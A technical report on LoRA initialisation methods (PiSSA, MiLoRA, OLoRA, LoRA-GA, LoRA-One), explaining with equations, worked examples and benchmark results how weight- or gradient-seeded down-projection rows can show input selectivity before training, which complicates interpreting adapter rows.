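# LoRA initialisations built from weights, gradients or activations, and how they affect readings of the down-projection

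## What the down-projection does and what input-selective means

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to fine-tune a large neural network, that is, to train a finished model further on new data, using fewer resources than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes every entry of every weight matrix. LoRA keeps the original matrices fixed and pairs each chosen one with two much smaller matrices, A and B. It trains only A and B, whose product BA acts as a correction to the original matrix. A, the down-projection, reduces the layer's input, often several thousand numbers, to a handful. The output of the adapter (the pair A and B) depends on the input only through those few numbers.

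In a fine-tuned model, one row of A may give large values on mathematical text and small ones elsewhere. For example, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained very small adapters on reasoning transcripts and found a direction that an automatic labeller described as "single-letter math variables and exponent tokens". Training may have taught the adapter to pick out such tokens. However, several popular methods compute A's starting values from the model's weights, from gradients or from activations, and with these methods a row may respond to mathematics before the first training step.

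### The LoRA equation

Let x be the input to a layer, a column of d_in numbers, and let W0 be the pretrained weight matrix of that layer, the base weight, with d_out rows and d_in columns. With an adapter attached, the layer computes

y = W0x + (α/r)BAx

where A is r × d_in and B is d_out × r. The user picks the rank r, which is far smaller than either dimension of W0, and the constant α, which sets the adapter's strength. For a 4,096 × 4,096 base weight and r = 16, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers against 16.8 million in W0. Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation, the manual for a widely used fine-tuning library, also offers α/√r in place of α/r. That changes the size of the correction and leaves its direction alone.

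If the rows of A are a₁ to aᵣ and the columns of B are b₁ to bᵣ, then BAx is the sum of the terms (aᵢ·x)bᵢ. The dot product of each row with the input sets how much of the matching column the adapter adds to the output. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes A as extracting features from the input and B as using them to make the output. A row of A is therefore a read direction, and aᵢ·x is that row's activation. Unlike the activations of many artificial neurons, it isn't cut off at zero, so a row gives a positive or negative value on almost every token. "Fires on mathematics" is shorthand for values that are larger on mathematical text, or of a different sign.

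Throughout this report, "down-projection" means the LoRA matrix A. This differs from `down_proj`, the name code libraries give to a pretrained matrix in a transformer's feed-forward blocks. That matrix is a base weight, and it can have a LoRA adapter with its own A.

Standard LoRA sets B to zero and fills A with random numbers. The product of the starting matrices, A0 and B0, is therefore zero whatever A0 contains, so fine-tuning begins exactly at the pretrained model, as Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Rate Matters*. According to *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024), the variance of the random numbers should be proportional to 1/d_in, or else Ax becomes too large in wide layers.

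Why not start both matrices at zero? Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's full weight matrix. By the chain rule the two factors have the gradients

gradient of A = (α/r)BᵀG  and  gradient of B = (α/r)GAᵀ.

If A and B both start at zero, both gradients are zero and neither factor can train, so at least one must start nonzero. By default, A starts nonzero and B starts at zero, so B changes at the first step, while A has no gradient until B is nonzero. MiCA, a method in Hugging Face's library, does the opposite. It starts A at zero, fills B with directions taken from the base weight, and trains only A. The input directions that a MiCA down-projection responds to therefore all come from training.

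In most other methods that compute their starting values, a seeded A (one whose starting matrix comes from weights, gradients or activations) comes with a nonzero B0, and adding B0A0 to the layer would change the model before training began. These methods therefore replace the frozen W0 with a residual weight, W0 − (α/r)B0A0, so that the layer still sums to W0 at the start. The effective update, the final weight minus W0, is then (α/r)(BA − B0A0). Lee and colleagues write the residual without the factor α/r, which restores the pretrained model exactly only when α equals r.

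### Singular vectors, and which side is which

Most seeding methods rest on the singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks any matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The σᵢ are the singular values, non-negative numbers sorted from largest to smallest. The vᵢ, the right singular vectors, are perpendicular directions of length one in the input space. The uᵢ, the left singular vectors, are the corresponding directions in the output space. For an input x, the formula gives Wx = Σ σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ, which has the same form as the adapter's sum. Each term measures x along vᵢ, multiplies the result by σᵢ, and outputs it along uᵢ. The first right singular vector is the input direction that W amplifies most. An A built from right singular vectors of W0 therefore measures the input along directions that the base layer already measures.

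The right singular vectors are the input directions only when the matrix multiplies a column of inputs, as in W0x. Much of the LoRA literature lays inputs out as rows instead. *PiSSA* (Meng, Wang and Zhang, 2024) uses Y = XW, where W has shape input × output, and sets A = US^(1/2) and B = S^(1/2)Vᵀ, where S holds the singular values. This W is the transpose of W0, and transposing a matrix swaps its left and right singular vectors, so the U in *PiSSA* holds the right singular vectors of W0. Someone who takes A from the U of W0 will initialise A with output directions, and if the layer is square, no shape error will reveal the mistake.

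The same hazard arises in other papers. *LoRA-DA* (2025) uses Y = Z(W0 + AB), again with inputs as rows, and *LoRA-Muon* (2026) writes the update as a product ABᵀ of two tall matrices. This report uses the column layout of the LoRA equation above throughout, and transposes formulas from row-layout papers to match: W0 is output × input, A is r × d_in, B is d_out × r, and right singular vectors lie on the input side. In an unfamiliar paper or saved file, the down-projection can be safely identified as the factor that multiplies the input first, whatever its letter.

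### Inherited and learned selectivity

A read direction is input-selective if its activation differs systematically between kinds of input, say between mathematical text and ordinary prose. A simple way to put a number on this uses the mean input over mathematical tokens, μ₁, the mean over the other tokens, μ₂, and the covariance matrix C of the inputs within each group (taken as equal for both). For a row a, the standardised gap is

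s(a) = a·(μ₁ − μ₂) / √(aᵀCa)

The measure s is the difference between the two groups' average activations divided by the typical spread of activations within a group. When s = 0 the averages are equal, and when s = 3 the groups hardly overlap. The measure misses some patterns, such as a row that activates strongly on a single rare token, but it is enough to make the definitions concrete.

Selectivity is inherited if A0 already had it, and learned if it appears only in the trained A. Many rows will have some of each. If a row's gap grows from 1 to 3 during training, the initial gap of 1 is inherited and the increase of 2 is learned. The comparison should use the same inputs x for both matrices, because adapters in earlier layers change the inputs to later layers, which can change a row's output even if the row itself hasn't changed.

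Selectivity can enter A from three sources. The simplest is the starting matrix, A0. If a method builds A0 from directions that already separate mathematics from prose in the base model, its rows are selective before training starts.

Chance is the second, and intuition about high-dimensional space misleads here. *LoRA-FA* (2023), which describes a variant of LoRA that never trains A, uses the classical fact that a random r-dimensional subspace of an m-dimensional space captures on average a share r/m of any given direction, measured in squared length. For one random row in 4,096 dimensions the share is 1/4,096. So the row picks up almost nothing of the difference between mathematics and prose, and it seems safe to conclude that it cannot be selective. But the row picks up equally little of everything else, and selectivity is a ratio. For a random row of length |a|, the top of s(a) is typically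 about |a||μ₁ − μ₂|/√d_in, and the bottom is about |a|√(tr C)/√d_in, where tr C is the total variance within a group, summed over all coordinates. The width of the layer cancels:

typical |s| ≈ |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(tr C)

If that ratio is one half, s has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.5 across random rows, and about one row in 22 has an s above 1 or below -1. A model with 32 layers, seven adapted matrices per layer and rank 16 has 3,584 rows, so about 160 of them would separate mathematics from prose that well without any training. An analyst who ranks the rows by their response to mathematics will see those rows first.

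The effect grows when activations are concentrated in a few directions. Each random row then responds mostly to those directions, so if one of them tracks mathematics, a large share of the rows will too. Zhu and colleagues work through the extreme case, in which all inputs lie in an r-dimensional subspace. Each input is then x = Fn, where F is a fixed d_in × r matrix and n is an r-dimensional vector. For any trained pair A\*, B\*, we can replace A\* with a random matrix Q and set B = B\*A\*F(QF)⁻¹, which gives BQx = B\*A\*x for every such input. The random projection therefore loses no information about the inputs. Real activations only approach this limit. Chance selectivity still counts as inherited because A0 had it, even though nobody designed it.

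The third source is training itself, and the gradient of A shows how it works. G is a sum over training tokens t of gₜxₜᵀ, where gₜ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output for that token. Row aᵢ therefore has the gradient

(α/r) Σₜ (bᵢ·gₜ)xₜ

which is a weighted sum of the training inputs themselves. Gradient descent pushes the row towards inputs for which adding more of bᵢ to the output would lower the loss, and away from inputs for which it would raise it. If mathematical tokens benefit from bᵢ and other tokens do not, the row turns towards mathematics. (Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient entry by entry, so in practice the steps follow this sum only loosely.) This is the learned selectivity that the analyst had in mind. How far a row actually turns is an empirical matter, and Zhu and colleagues found trained A matrices to be alike when they shared a start, whatever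 the task.

### Why a single row is ambiguous above rank 1

There is a further difficulty, and it affects seeded and random starts alike. Take any invertible r × r matrix M. Then

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

so the pair BM⁻¹ and MA gives the same model as B and A on every input. Its rows are different, though. With r = 2, let a₁ respond to mathematics and a₂ to dates. One valid choice of M turns these rows into a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂, with (b₁ + b₂)/2 and (b₁ − b₂)/2 as the matching columns. Multiply out and the cross terms cancel, leaving the original product. In the first version the analyst finds one mathematics row and one date row; in the second, two rows that each mix the two. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, conclude that interpreting the raw activations of an ordinary adapter above rank 1 is an ill-posed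 problem. Their own design keeps only the few largest positive activations for each token, which rules out mixing of this kind and leaves only reordering and a common positive rescaling of the rows.

Deleting a row to measure its importance does not avoid the problem, because the result can depend on how BA is factorised. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that under certain conditions, deleting one numbered row and its column can change BA by any amount at or above its smallest nonzero singular value, even though BA is the same before the deletion. The change can be large when M makes two rows nearly parallel. Their columns then become very large and nearly opposite, so the two contributions almost cancel. Deleting one row and its column leaves the other contribution uncancelled.

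Training produces one particular A, but this only partly justifies interpreting its individual rows. Row 3 of the trained A developed from row 3 of A0, so comparing the two is a fair way to study that row's history. But with a Gaussian random start and plain gradient descent, rotating A0 rotates A in the same way at every later step, and the rotated start is exactly as likely as the original. The run could therefore have produced the mixed rows as easily as the clean ones. Adam breaks this symmetry by rescaling each entry separately, so its steps favour some factorisations over others, but nothing in that rescaling guarantees rows that match human categories.

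Some properties of an adapter are the same for every choice of M. One is the space spanned by the rows of A, provided the rows are linearly independent, as *LoRA-Muon* proves. So if some combination of the rows responds to mathematics in one version of the adapter, some combination does in every version. Another is the SVD of BA, which *W2T* (2026) uses as a standard rank-by-rank description of an adapter. The right singular vectors are read directions that do not depend on M, and they are unique up to sign as long as the nonzero singular values differ. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) says that neural networks that take adapter weights as input should likewise give the same output for every invertible M.

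At rank 1 most of the trouble disappears, because M is a single nonzero number and only the length and sign of the one row remain free. Changing the length does not affect the standardised gap, and changing the sign only flips the gap's sign. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), which pairs one read vector with one write vector in each adapter, scores every direction at both signs and keeps the better score. Masiak and colleagues caution that at rank 1 a single direction has to carry the whole fine-tune, so its activations will tend to mix several meanings even though the direction itself is well defined.

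## Starting from the base weights: PiSSA, MiLoRA and OLoRA

The simplest way to initialise A uses only the pretrained model. PiSSA, MiLoRA and OLoRA, all published in 2024, factorise each base weight matrix once before training and copy part of the result into A and B. They copy different parts, and the reasons given for PiSSA and MiLoRA contradict each other. But in all three, the rows of A0 measure something the pretrained layer already computes.

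### The three procedures

PiSSA has four steps:

1. Compute the SVD of the base weight, W0 = UΣVᵀ. (Σ here is the diagonal matrix of singular values, not a sum sign.)
2. Keep the r largest singular values, Σᵣ, and the matching columns of U and V, called Uᵣ and Vᵣ.
3. Set A0 = Σᵣ^(1/2)Vᵣᵀ and B0 = UᵣΣᵣ^(1/2).
4. Subtract the product from W0, freeze what remains, and train A and B as in ordinary LoRA.

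Row i of A0 is therefore √σᵢvᵢᵀ, and column i of B0 is √σᵢuᵢ. The rows of A0 are perpendicular and ordered from longest to shortest. Meng and colleagues timed an exact SVD at about 435 seconds, against 4 to 23 seconds for a randomised approximation that gave nearly the same training loss. Most users will use the approximation, so their A0 will differ slightly from the one an exact SVD would give.

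*MiLoRA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formulas but builds A0 and B0 from the r smallest singular values and their vectors. When a matrix has more inputs than outputs, "smallest" excludes the extra input directions, to which the layer doesn't respond. A 1,024 × 4,096 base weight, for example, has 1,024 singular values and 3,072 extra input directions, and MiLoRA uses only the r smallest of the 1,024.

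*OLoRA* (Büyükakyüz, 2024) uses a different factorisation, the QR decomposition W0 = QR, in which the columns of Q are perpendicular and of length one, and R is zero below its diagonal. B0 is the first r columns of Q, and A0 is the first r rows of R. The first column of Q is the first column of W0 rescaled to length one, the second is the part of W0's second column perpendicular to the first, also rescaled, and so on. So the first r columns of Q depend only on how the layer responds to its first r input coordinates. The order of the input coordinates is arbitrary, so the decomposition doesn't rank directions by importance. *QR-LoRA* (2025), a related method that trains one number per direction, reorders the columns during the decomposition to get such a ranking.

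Büyükakyüz calls the columns of Q the left singular vectors of W0 and expects the singular values of B0A0 to be a subset of those of W0. Neither is true in general. For example, if W0 has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), Q is the identity matrix. At rank 1, A0 is then (1, 1), and the only nonzero singular value of B0A0 is √2, about 1.41, whereas the singular values of W0 are about 1.62 and 0.62.

The name "OLoRA" is also ambiguous. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, use it for the initialisation B0 = Uᵣ, A0 = Vᵣᵀ, which is PiSSA without the singular values and involves no QR decomposition.

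### The residual weight

PiSSA initialises B0A0 as the best rank-r approximation to W0. When α = r, as Meng and colleagues set it throughout, the residual weight is the SVD of W0 without the terms used to initialise the adapter. PiSSA freezes the terms from r + 1 onwards, and MiLoRA freezes all but the last r terms.

With other values of α, the frozen residual W0 − (α/r)B0A0 keeps (1 − α/r)σᵢ along each chosen direction, so it is no longer "the pretrained weight without its principal part". If α = 2r, for example, the residual contains −σᵢ there and the adapter contributes 2σᵢ, which still add up to σᵢ.

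The adapter now holds part of the pretrained model, so BA no longer represents only the change made by training, as it does in ordinary LoRA (up to the factor α/r). Before the first training step, BA in a PiSSA adapter contains the r largest singular components of W0, although the effective update is zero. An SVD of BA at that point would return the base layer's own singular vectors. Only the difference BA − B0A0 reflects training, and its rank can be as high as 2r.

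Replacing the base weight also has a practical drawback. *TLoRA* (2026) argues that users must either recompute the initialisation at inference or store an extra set of weights, and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) calls it infeasible to store only the trained adapter. The second claim is too strong for PiSSA, because Meng and colleagues show how to convert its adapter exactly into an ordinary one of twice the rank.

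PiSSA also reduces rounding error when the frozen matrix is stored in 4-bit numbers to save memory. The residual has lost its largest components, so its entries spread less widely and rounding introduces less error. Meng and colleagues measured an average error reduction of about 19% on Meta's open model LLaMA 2-7B, using five iterations of rounding and decomposing. After the first iteration, the SVD is of W0 minus the rounded residual, so the rows of A0 are no longer exactly singular vectors of W0.

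### What a seeded row reads

The left singular vectors are perpendicular and of length one. Multiplying the SVD of W0 from the left by uᵢᵀ therefore removes every term except the i-th:

uᵢᵀW0x = σᵢvᵢᵀx

Row i of a PiSSA or MiLoRA start is √σᵢvᵢᵀ, so its activation is

√σᵢvᵢᵀx = uᵢᵀW0x / √σᵢ

W0x is the base layer's output before any bias. The row's activation is the component of that output along uᵢ, rescaled. For OLoRA, R = QᵀW0, so row i's activation is qᵢᵀW0x with no rescaling, where qᵢ is the i-th column of Q.

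Rescaling a row does not change its standardised gap s, so a starting row has the same gap as the pretrained layer's output along uᵢ. Measuring it requires only the base model. If row 5 of a PiSSA start separates mathematics from prose with s = 2, the base layer's output along u₅ does too, and the row inherits all of that selectivity from the base model.

MiLoRA has the same problem, even though its rows come from directions that the layer almost ignores. A direction with σᵢ = 0.01 barely affects the layer's output, but σᵢ cancels out of the gap. The input may vary strongly with mathematical content along vᵢ because another layer uses that variation, while this layer passes on very little of it. A MiLoRA row along such a direction is selective before training, and the small singular value only makes the row short.

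None of the three methods uses task data. *TaRA* (2026) calls PiSSA "data-agnostic" for this reason, and Lee and colleagues class all three as data-free. With the same method, base model, layer and rank, adapters for tax law and organic chemistry start from the same A, apart from arbitrary signs and numerical error. The A0 of a rank-8 PiSSA adapter is also the first eight rows of the rank-16 one. So if an analyst finds the same mathematics row in two PiSSA adapters trained on different data, the match doesn't replicate a learned feature, because it is expected from their shared start. In *KaSA*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) raise a related concern about performance, that matrices initialised this way "inherit knowledge from the base model" which may be irrelevant to the task.

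The SVD also makes single rows look more meaningful than they would in an ordinary adapter. In PiSSA, row 1 starts as the input direction that the layer amplifies most, row 2 as the next, and so on, whereas a random initialisation has no preferred set of rows because a rotated version was equally likely. A clear interpretation of row 1 may well be correct, but it would describe the pretrained layer rather than the effect of fine-tuning.

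For example, let W0 = diag(4, 1), whose singular vectors are the coordinate axes, and let r = α = 1. For the input x = (3, 1), the base layer outputs (12, 1).

| Method | A0 | B0, written as a row | Residual weight | Activation at x = (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiSSA | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | diag(0, 1) | 6 = 12/√4 |
| MiLoRA | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | diag(4, 0) | 1 = 1/√1 |
| OLoRA | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | diag(0, 1) | 12 |

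If the first coordinate is large on mathematical text and the second is large on dates, a PiSSA adapter meant for translating recipes starts with a mathematics row, and a MiLoRA adapter for the same job starts with a date row. Swapping the two diagonal entries gives W0 = diag(1, 4). PiSSA uses the larger value, so its A0 becomes (0, 2), while MiLoRA's becomes (1, 0). OLoRA also gives (1, 0), because it takes the first column whatever its size.

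### Tune the principal directions, or spare them

Meng and colleagues argue for training the directions with the largest singular values. The layer has most effect in these directions, so training them should come close to full fine-tuning while updating far fewer parameters. Meng and colleagues also attribute LoRA's slow early progress to its standard initialisation, in which B is zero and A is random. The first gradients are then small or point in arbitrary directions, and LoRA spends its early steps moving away from its starting point.

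MiLoRA is based on the same premise as PiSSA, that the principal components hold the important pretrained knowledge. Wang, Li and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that fine-tuning should leave those components alone and work in the minor ones, which earlier research had associated with noise and rare information. They considered a strict constraint to keep training in the minor components but chose to guide it only through the initialisation, so training can still move out of them.

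The 2024 results conflicted as sharply as the rationales. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 2-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. PiSSA scored 53.07%, full fine-tuning 49.05% and LoRA 42.30%. They also initialised adapters from the principal, middle and minor singular components of three models, and the principal components gave the best accuracy each time. In the MiLoRA experiments, by Wang, Li and colleagues, PiSSA came last on commonsense, mathematics and visual tasks, though not on instruction following. On eight commonsense benchmarks with the same base model, PiSSA averaged 73.8%, LoRA 77.6% and MiLoRA 79.2%, though the LoRA figure came from an earlier paper. Wang, Li and colleagues also compared initialisations from different components, and on GSM8K they got 60.7% from principal components, 63.2% from randomly chosen ones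 and 64.0% from minor ones.

Wang, Li and colleagues then looked for the cause. They trained all three methods at rank 128 on 100,000 examples, first with PiSSA's published settings (a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128) and then with their own. Under the PiSSA settings, the GSM8K scores were 51.3% for PiSSA, 41.5% for LoRA and 40.0% for MiLoRA. Under their own, LoRA rose to 56.6% and MiLoRA to 58.6%, while PiSSA stayed at 51.3%. Both groups' rankings were therefore reproducible, and the difference between them came from the training settings. Neither ranking is much of a guide to choosing a method now, because Lee and colleagues found that the methods performed nearly equally when the learning rate was tuned for each.

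Wang, Li and colleagues report more direct evidence on whether to leave the principal directions untrained. They trained each model on mathematics, then measured how far its predictions on Wikipedia text differed from the base model's. The loss was 2.54 for MiLoRA, 3.24 for LoRA and 6.07 for PiSSA. This fits the idea that training the principal directions overwrites more of what the base model learned, although larger weight changes of any kind could also produce PiSSA's high loss.

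*AILoRA* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses both rationales in the same model. It adapts two of the matrices in each attention block, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The query matrix helps to set which tokens a given token draws on, and the value matrix produces the content that moves. When Ji and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a smaller language model, the query matrices changed more than the value matrices. The researchers therefore initialise the query adapters from principal components, to speed up adaptation, and the value adapters from minor ones, to preserve general features.

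The gains were small. On the GLUE language-understanding benchmark, RoBERTa-large averaged 88.9 with AILoRA and 88.3 to 88.6 with the alternatives. The asymmetry between the query and value initialisations matters more for reading the down-projections. Both adapters receive the same input, but AILoRA takes their initial read directions from opposite ends of two different spectra, so the initialisation alone can explain a difference in what they respond to.

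### Size or direction

PiSSA's start differs from LoRA's in two ways. Its rows point along singular vectors, and they are also long. The diag(4, 1) example shows what length does. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the first step changes the layer's weight by approximately

−η(B0B0ᵀG + GA0ᵀA0)

where G is the gradient for the full weight matrix. For PiSSA, B0B0ᵀ and A0ᵀA0 both equal diag(4, 0). Had both factors pointed the same way with length one, each product would have been diag(1, 0). The singular value thus makes the first change four times larger without altering its direction. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove a general version, in which PiSSA's first change is, to leading order, at least σᵣ times that of the unit-length start.

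Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* that this amplification is the main source of PiSSA's benefit. Adam moves each entry of A and B by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so the change in BA grows with the sizes of A and B. Doubling both roughly doubles the early change in BA, much as doubling the learning rate would. This would also explain the pattern in the MiLoRA experiments. At a very low learning rate, large initial A and B make up for steps that are too small, and at a better learning rate LoRA no longer needs them.

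To test the claim, they kept the size and replaced the directions. They took A0 and B0 from a fixed set of sine waves, which contains no information about the pretrained weights, and scaled them so that the entries of B0A0 were as large on average as PiSSA's. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 2-7B at ranks 16 and 128 and averaged the scores on two mathematics and two coding benchmarks. PiSSA scored 25.0 and its sine-wave substitute 24.3. For MiLoRA the figures were 21.1 and 21.2. Ordinary LoRA averaged about 21.8 on the same tests, so size alone recovered roughly three-quarters of PiSSA's advantage. (LoRA-GA, which seeds from gradients, was the clear exception and lost nearly four points.)

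This is good evidence, but it has limits. All these runs used PiSSA's low learning rate, where extra size should help most, and the directions may still have contributed something, since PiSSA kept a lead of 51.4 to 49.5 on GSM8K at rank 128. Even so, good performance from a PiSSA adapter is weak evidence that its read directions suit the task, because sine waves that suit no particular task did almost as well.

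Directions seem to matter more in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check of the model's answers, such as a comparison with the known solution, supplies the reward. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), which compares more than 12 methods, finds that PiSSA and MiLoRA become unstable or collapse here. The paper attributes this to their focus on principal components, which is an odd explanation for MiLoRA, since it starts from the minor ones.

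Zhang, Zhu and colleagues separated the factors more carefully in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. LoRA averaged 62.40% across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.71% for MiLoRA and 4.57% for PiSSA. Removing the singular values while keeping PiSSA's directions delayed the collapse and made it milder, consistent with the size explanation. The same change almost fixed MiLoRA, which is harder to explain by size because the smallest singular values of a pretrained matrix are usually well below 1, so removing them makes the rows of A0 longer.

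They then kept PiSSA's directions at unit length and set B0 to zero, as in ordinary LoRA. This start, LoRA-RLPO, reached 65.03%, the best average of the group. It also clearly beat two starts whose rows were equally long and perpendicular but came from cosine and wavelet patterns, so the singular directions had an effect here that size can't explain. The evidence comes from one small model, but it rules out the claim that directions never matter.

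An analyst can't infer from an unmodified base weight that A started as noise. LoRA-RLPO sets B0 to zero, so B0A0 is also zero and the method needs no residual weight. It freezes the pretrained matrix unchanged, as ordinary LoRA does, but every row of A0 is a singular vector of W0.

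## Starting from the gradient: LoRA-GA and its successors

PiSSA, MiLoRA and OLoRA give every task the same A0, because they use only the base weights. LoRA-GA and its successors run a sample of the fine-tuning data through the pretrained model, compute gradients of the loss, and build A0 from those gradients. The gradients depend on the correct answers in the sample, so A0 differs from task to task, and its rows can respond strongly to the task's typical inputs before LoRA training begins.

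### Which inputs shape a gradient

Recall that a layer's gradient is a sum over tokens, where xₜ is token t's input to the layer and gₜ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. Each term is an outer product, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is entry i of gₜ times entry j of xₜ. (The terms have this form because a small change D in the weight matrix changes the loss by about gₜ·(Dxₜ) through token t.) Over the whole sample,

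G = Σₜ gₜxₜᵀ

From here on, σᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ are the singular values and vectors of G, not of W0. Multiplying G from the left by uᵢᵀ, as with W0 earlier, and dividing by σᵢ gives

vᵢ = (1/σᵢ) Σₜ (uᵢ·gₜ)xₜ

Each right singular vector vᵢ with a nonzero singular value is a weighted sum of the sampled inputs. A token's weight is the component of its error signal gₜ along uᵢ. If changing the layer's output at a token would barely affect the loss, gₜ is close to zero and the token contributes little. A down-projection row set to vᵢ responds most to inputs that resemble the heavily weighted ones.

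Such a row responds only roughly to the base model's mistakes. Contributions from tokens with similar inputs and opposite error signals cancel, so consistent errors count for more than scattered ones. Longer input vectors also count for more. And gₜ includes error from predictions at later tokens as well as at token t, because later tokens draw on token t through attention. A word in the prompt can therefore carry a large error signal even when the trainer excludes the prompt from the loss.

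A row seeded from the gradient also does not necessarily respond more to mathematics than to prose. If the sample contains only mathematics, v₁ may consist largely of a component that all text shares, and the row will then respond to prose too.

### How LoRA-GA chooses its directions

Wang, Yu and Li (2024) designed *LoRA-GA* to make LoRA train faster. In their experiments, LoRA typically needed five to six times as many steps as full fine-tuning to reach the same performance at the same learning rate. They chose A0 and B0 so that the first LoRA step changes the weight in nearly the same direction as the first step of full fine-tuning.

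Let c be the factor in front of BA, for which LoRA-GA uses α/√r, and let η be the learning rate. With plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning changes the weight by −ηG at the first step. LoRA's first change, given earlier for c = 1, is approximately −ηc²(B0B0ᵀG + GA0ᵀA0). LoRA-GA therefore minimises

‖c²(B0B0ᵀG + GA0ᵀA0) − ζG‖

over A0 and B0. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The positive constant ζ allows the LoRA step to be longer or shorter than the full one, since only its direction has to match.

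Theorem 3.1 of the paper gives the solution. Take the first 2r singular directions of G and split them into two sets of r. Fill A0 with the right singular vectors of one set and B0 with the left singular vectors of the other, all multiplied by √ζ/c. The term with A0 then reproduces its own set's part of the SVD of G, and the term with B0 reproduces the rest. Together they give

ζ(σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ₂ᵣu₂ᵣv₂ᵣᵀ)

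No other choice of A0 and B0 can do better, because each term has rank at most r, their sum therefore has rank at most 2r, and by the Eckart–Young theorem a truncated SVD is the closest matrix of a given rank. If A0 and B0 used the same r directions, the sum would count those directions twice and miss directions r + 1 to 2r.

The theorem doesn't determine which half goes to A. By convention, LoRA-GA gives directions 1 to r to A and r + 1 to 2r to B, so A0 holds the gradient's leading input directions. The reverse would match the gradient equally well, but A0 would then respond to entirely different inputs.

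The full procedure is:

1. Run a sampled batch through the pretrained model and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient G of one layer at a time, discarding each after use to save memory.
3. Take the SVD of G.
4. Set the rows of A0 to v₁, …, vᵣ and the columns of B0 to uᵣ₊₁, …, u₂ᵣ, and multiply both matrices by d_out^(1/4)/γ, where γ is a setting the user picks.
5. Replace W0 with the residual weight W0 − cB0A0, then train as usual.

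The multiplier in step 4 keeps the size of the adapter's output stable across ranks and layer widths. The paper's algorithm listing divides by √γ instead of γ, so a reported γ is of little use without the code. On Llama 2-7B, the whole initialisation took about 75 seconds.

LoRA-GA drops the singular values, so all rows of A0 have the same length. Wang, Yu and Li show a gradient matrix in which a few directions account for nearly all of the squared singular values. In a layer like that, row 16 initially has the same length as row 1 even though it represents a tiny part of the gradient, and its direction may depend more on the particular batch than on the task.

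### A rank-1 example

Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs, and a sample of three tokens.

| Token | Input xₜ | Error signal gₜ |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Date | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Comma | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) |

The base model does worst on the exponent and already handles the comma. Summing the outer products gives, row by row,

G = [[2, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0]]

The singular values are 2 and 1, with v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1)ᵀ. At rank 1, A0 is therefore proportional to (1, 0, 0) and B0 to (0, 1)ᵀ. With both at length one,

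GA0ᵀA0 = [[2, 0, 0], [0, 0, 0]]  and  B0B0ᵀG = [[0, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0]]

and the sum is exactly G. A rank-1 adapter thus matches a rank-2 gradient at its first step.

The single row of A0 responds to the exponent, which has the largest error, and gives zero for the date and the comma. An analyst who inspected this adapter before training would therefore already find an exponent detector.

The first training step adds a direction that the seed lacks. With c = 1, the gradient of A is B0ᵀG = (0, 1, 0), so plain gradient descent moves the row from (1, 0, 0) to (1, −η, 0). The row's response to exponents comes entirely from the seed, and the step adds a small response to dates. At any rank, the first gradient of A on the batch that produced the seed lies along vᵣ₊₁ to v₂ᵣ, perpendicular to every row of A0. LoRA-GA separates these directions by design, though later steps, fresh batches and the Adam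 optimiser soon complicate the separation.

### Do the gradient directions help?

Wang, Yu and Li fine-tuned Llama 2-7B at rank 8 on 100,000 mathematics examples. On GSM8K, LoRA-GA scored 53.6%, ordinary LoRA 42.1% and full fine-tuning 54.2%. LoRA-GA's lead over LoRA was only 5.9 points at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and it largely disappeared in Lee and colleagues' tuned comparison.

An ablation is more informative about A0. Random matrices with LoRA-GA's scaling scored 42.8%, gradient directions without the scaling 46.7%, and gradient directions with it 53.6%. At similar size, gradient directions therefore scored almost 11 points higher than random ones. This agrees with the sine-wave experiment described earlier, in which LoRA-GA was the exception. Gradient directions seem to contain something useful for the task, at least at these learning rates.

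### What the successors change

LoRA-One keeps LoRA-GA's directions in A0 but changes B0. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently*, later published as *LoRA-One*, study a linear layer that needs a low-rank change Δ to fit the new task. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the gradient at the start is close to −Δ, and the product of each matching pair uᵢ and vᵢ is a piece of Δ. LoRA-GA pairs v₁ with uᵣ₊₁, so its starting product cannot approximate Δ. In a small simulation, LoRA-GA's error stayed high throughout training. LoRA-One therefore takes both factors from singular directions 1 to r.

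In the rank-1 example, LoRA-One keeps A0 proportional to (1, 0, 0) but makes B0 proportional to (1, 0)ᵀ. The first step then does not correct the date error at all. It also changes only the length of A's row, not its direction, because the first gradient of A is now parallel to A0.

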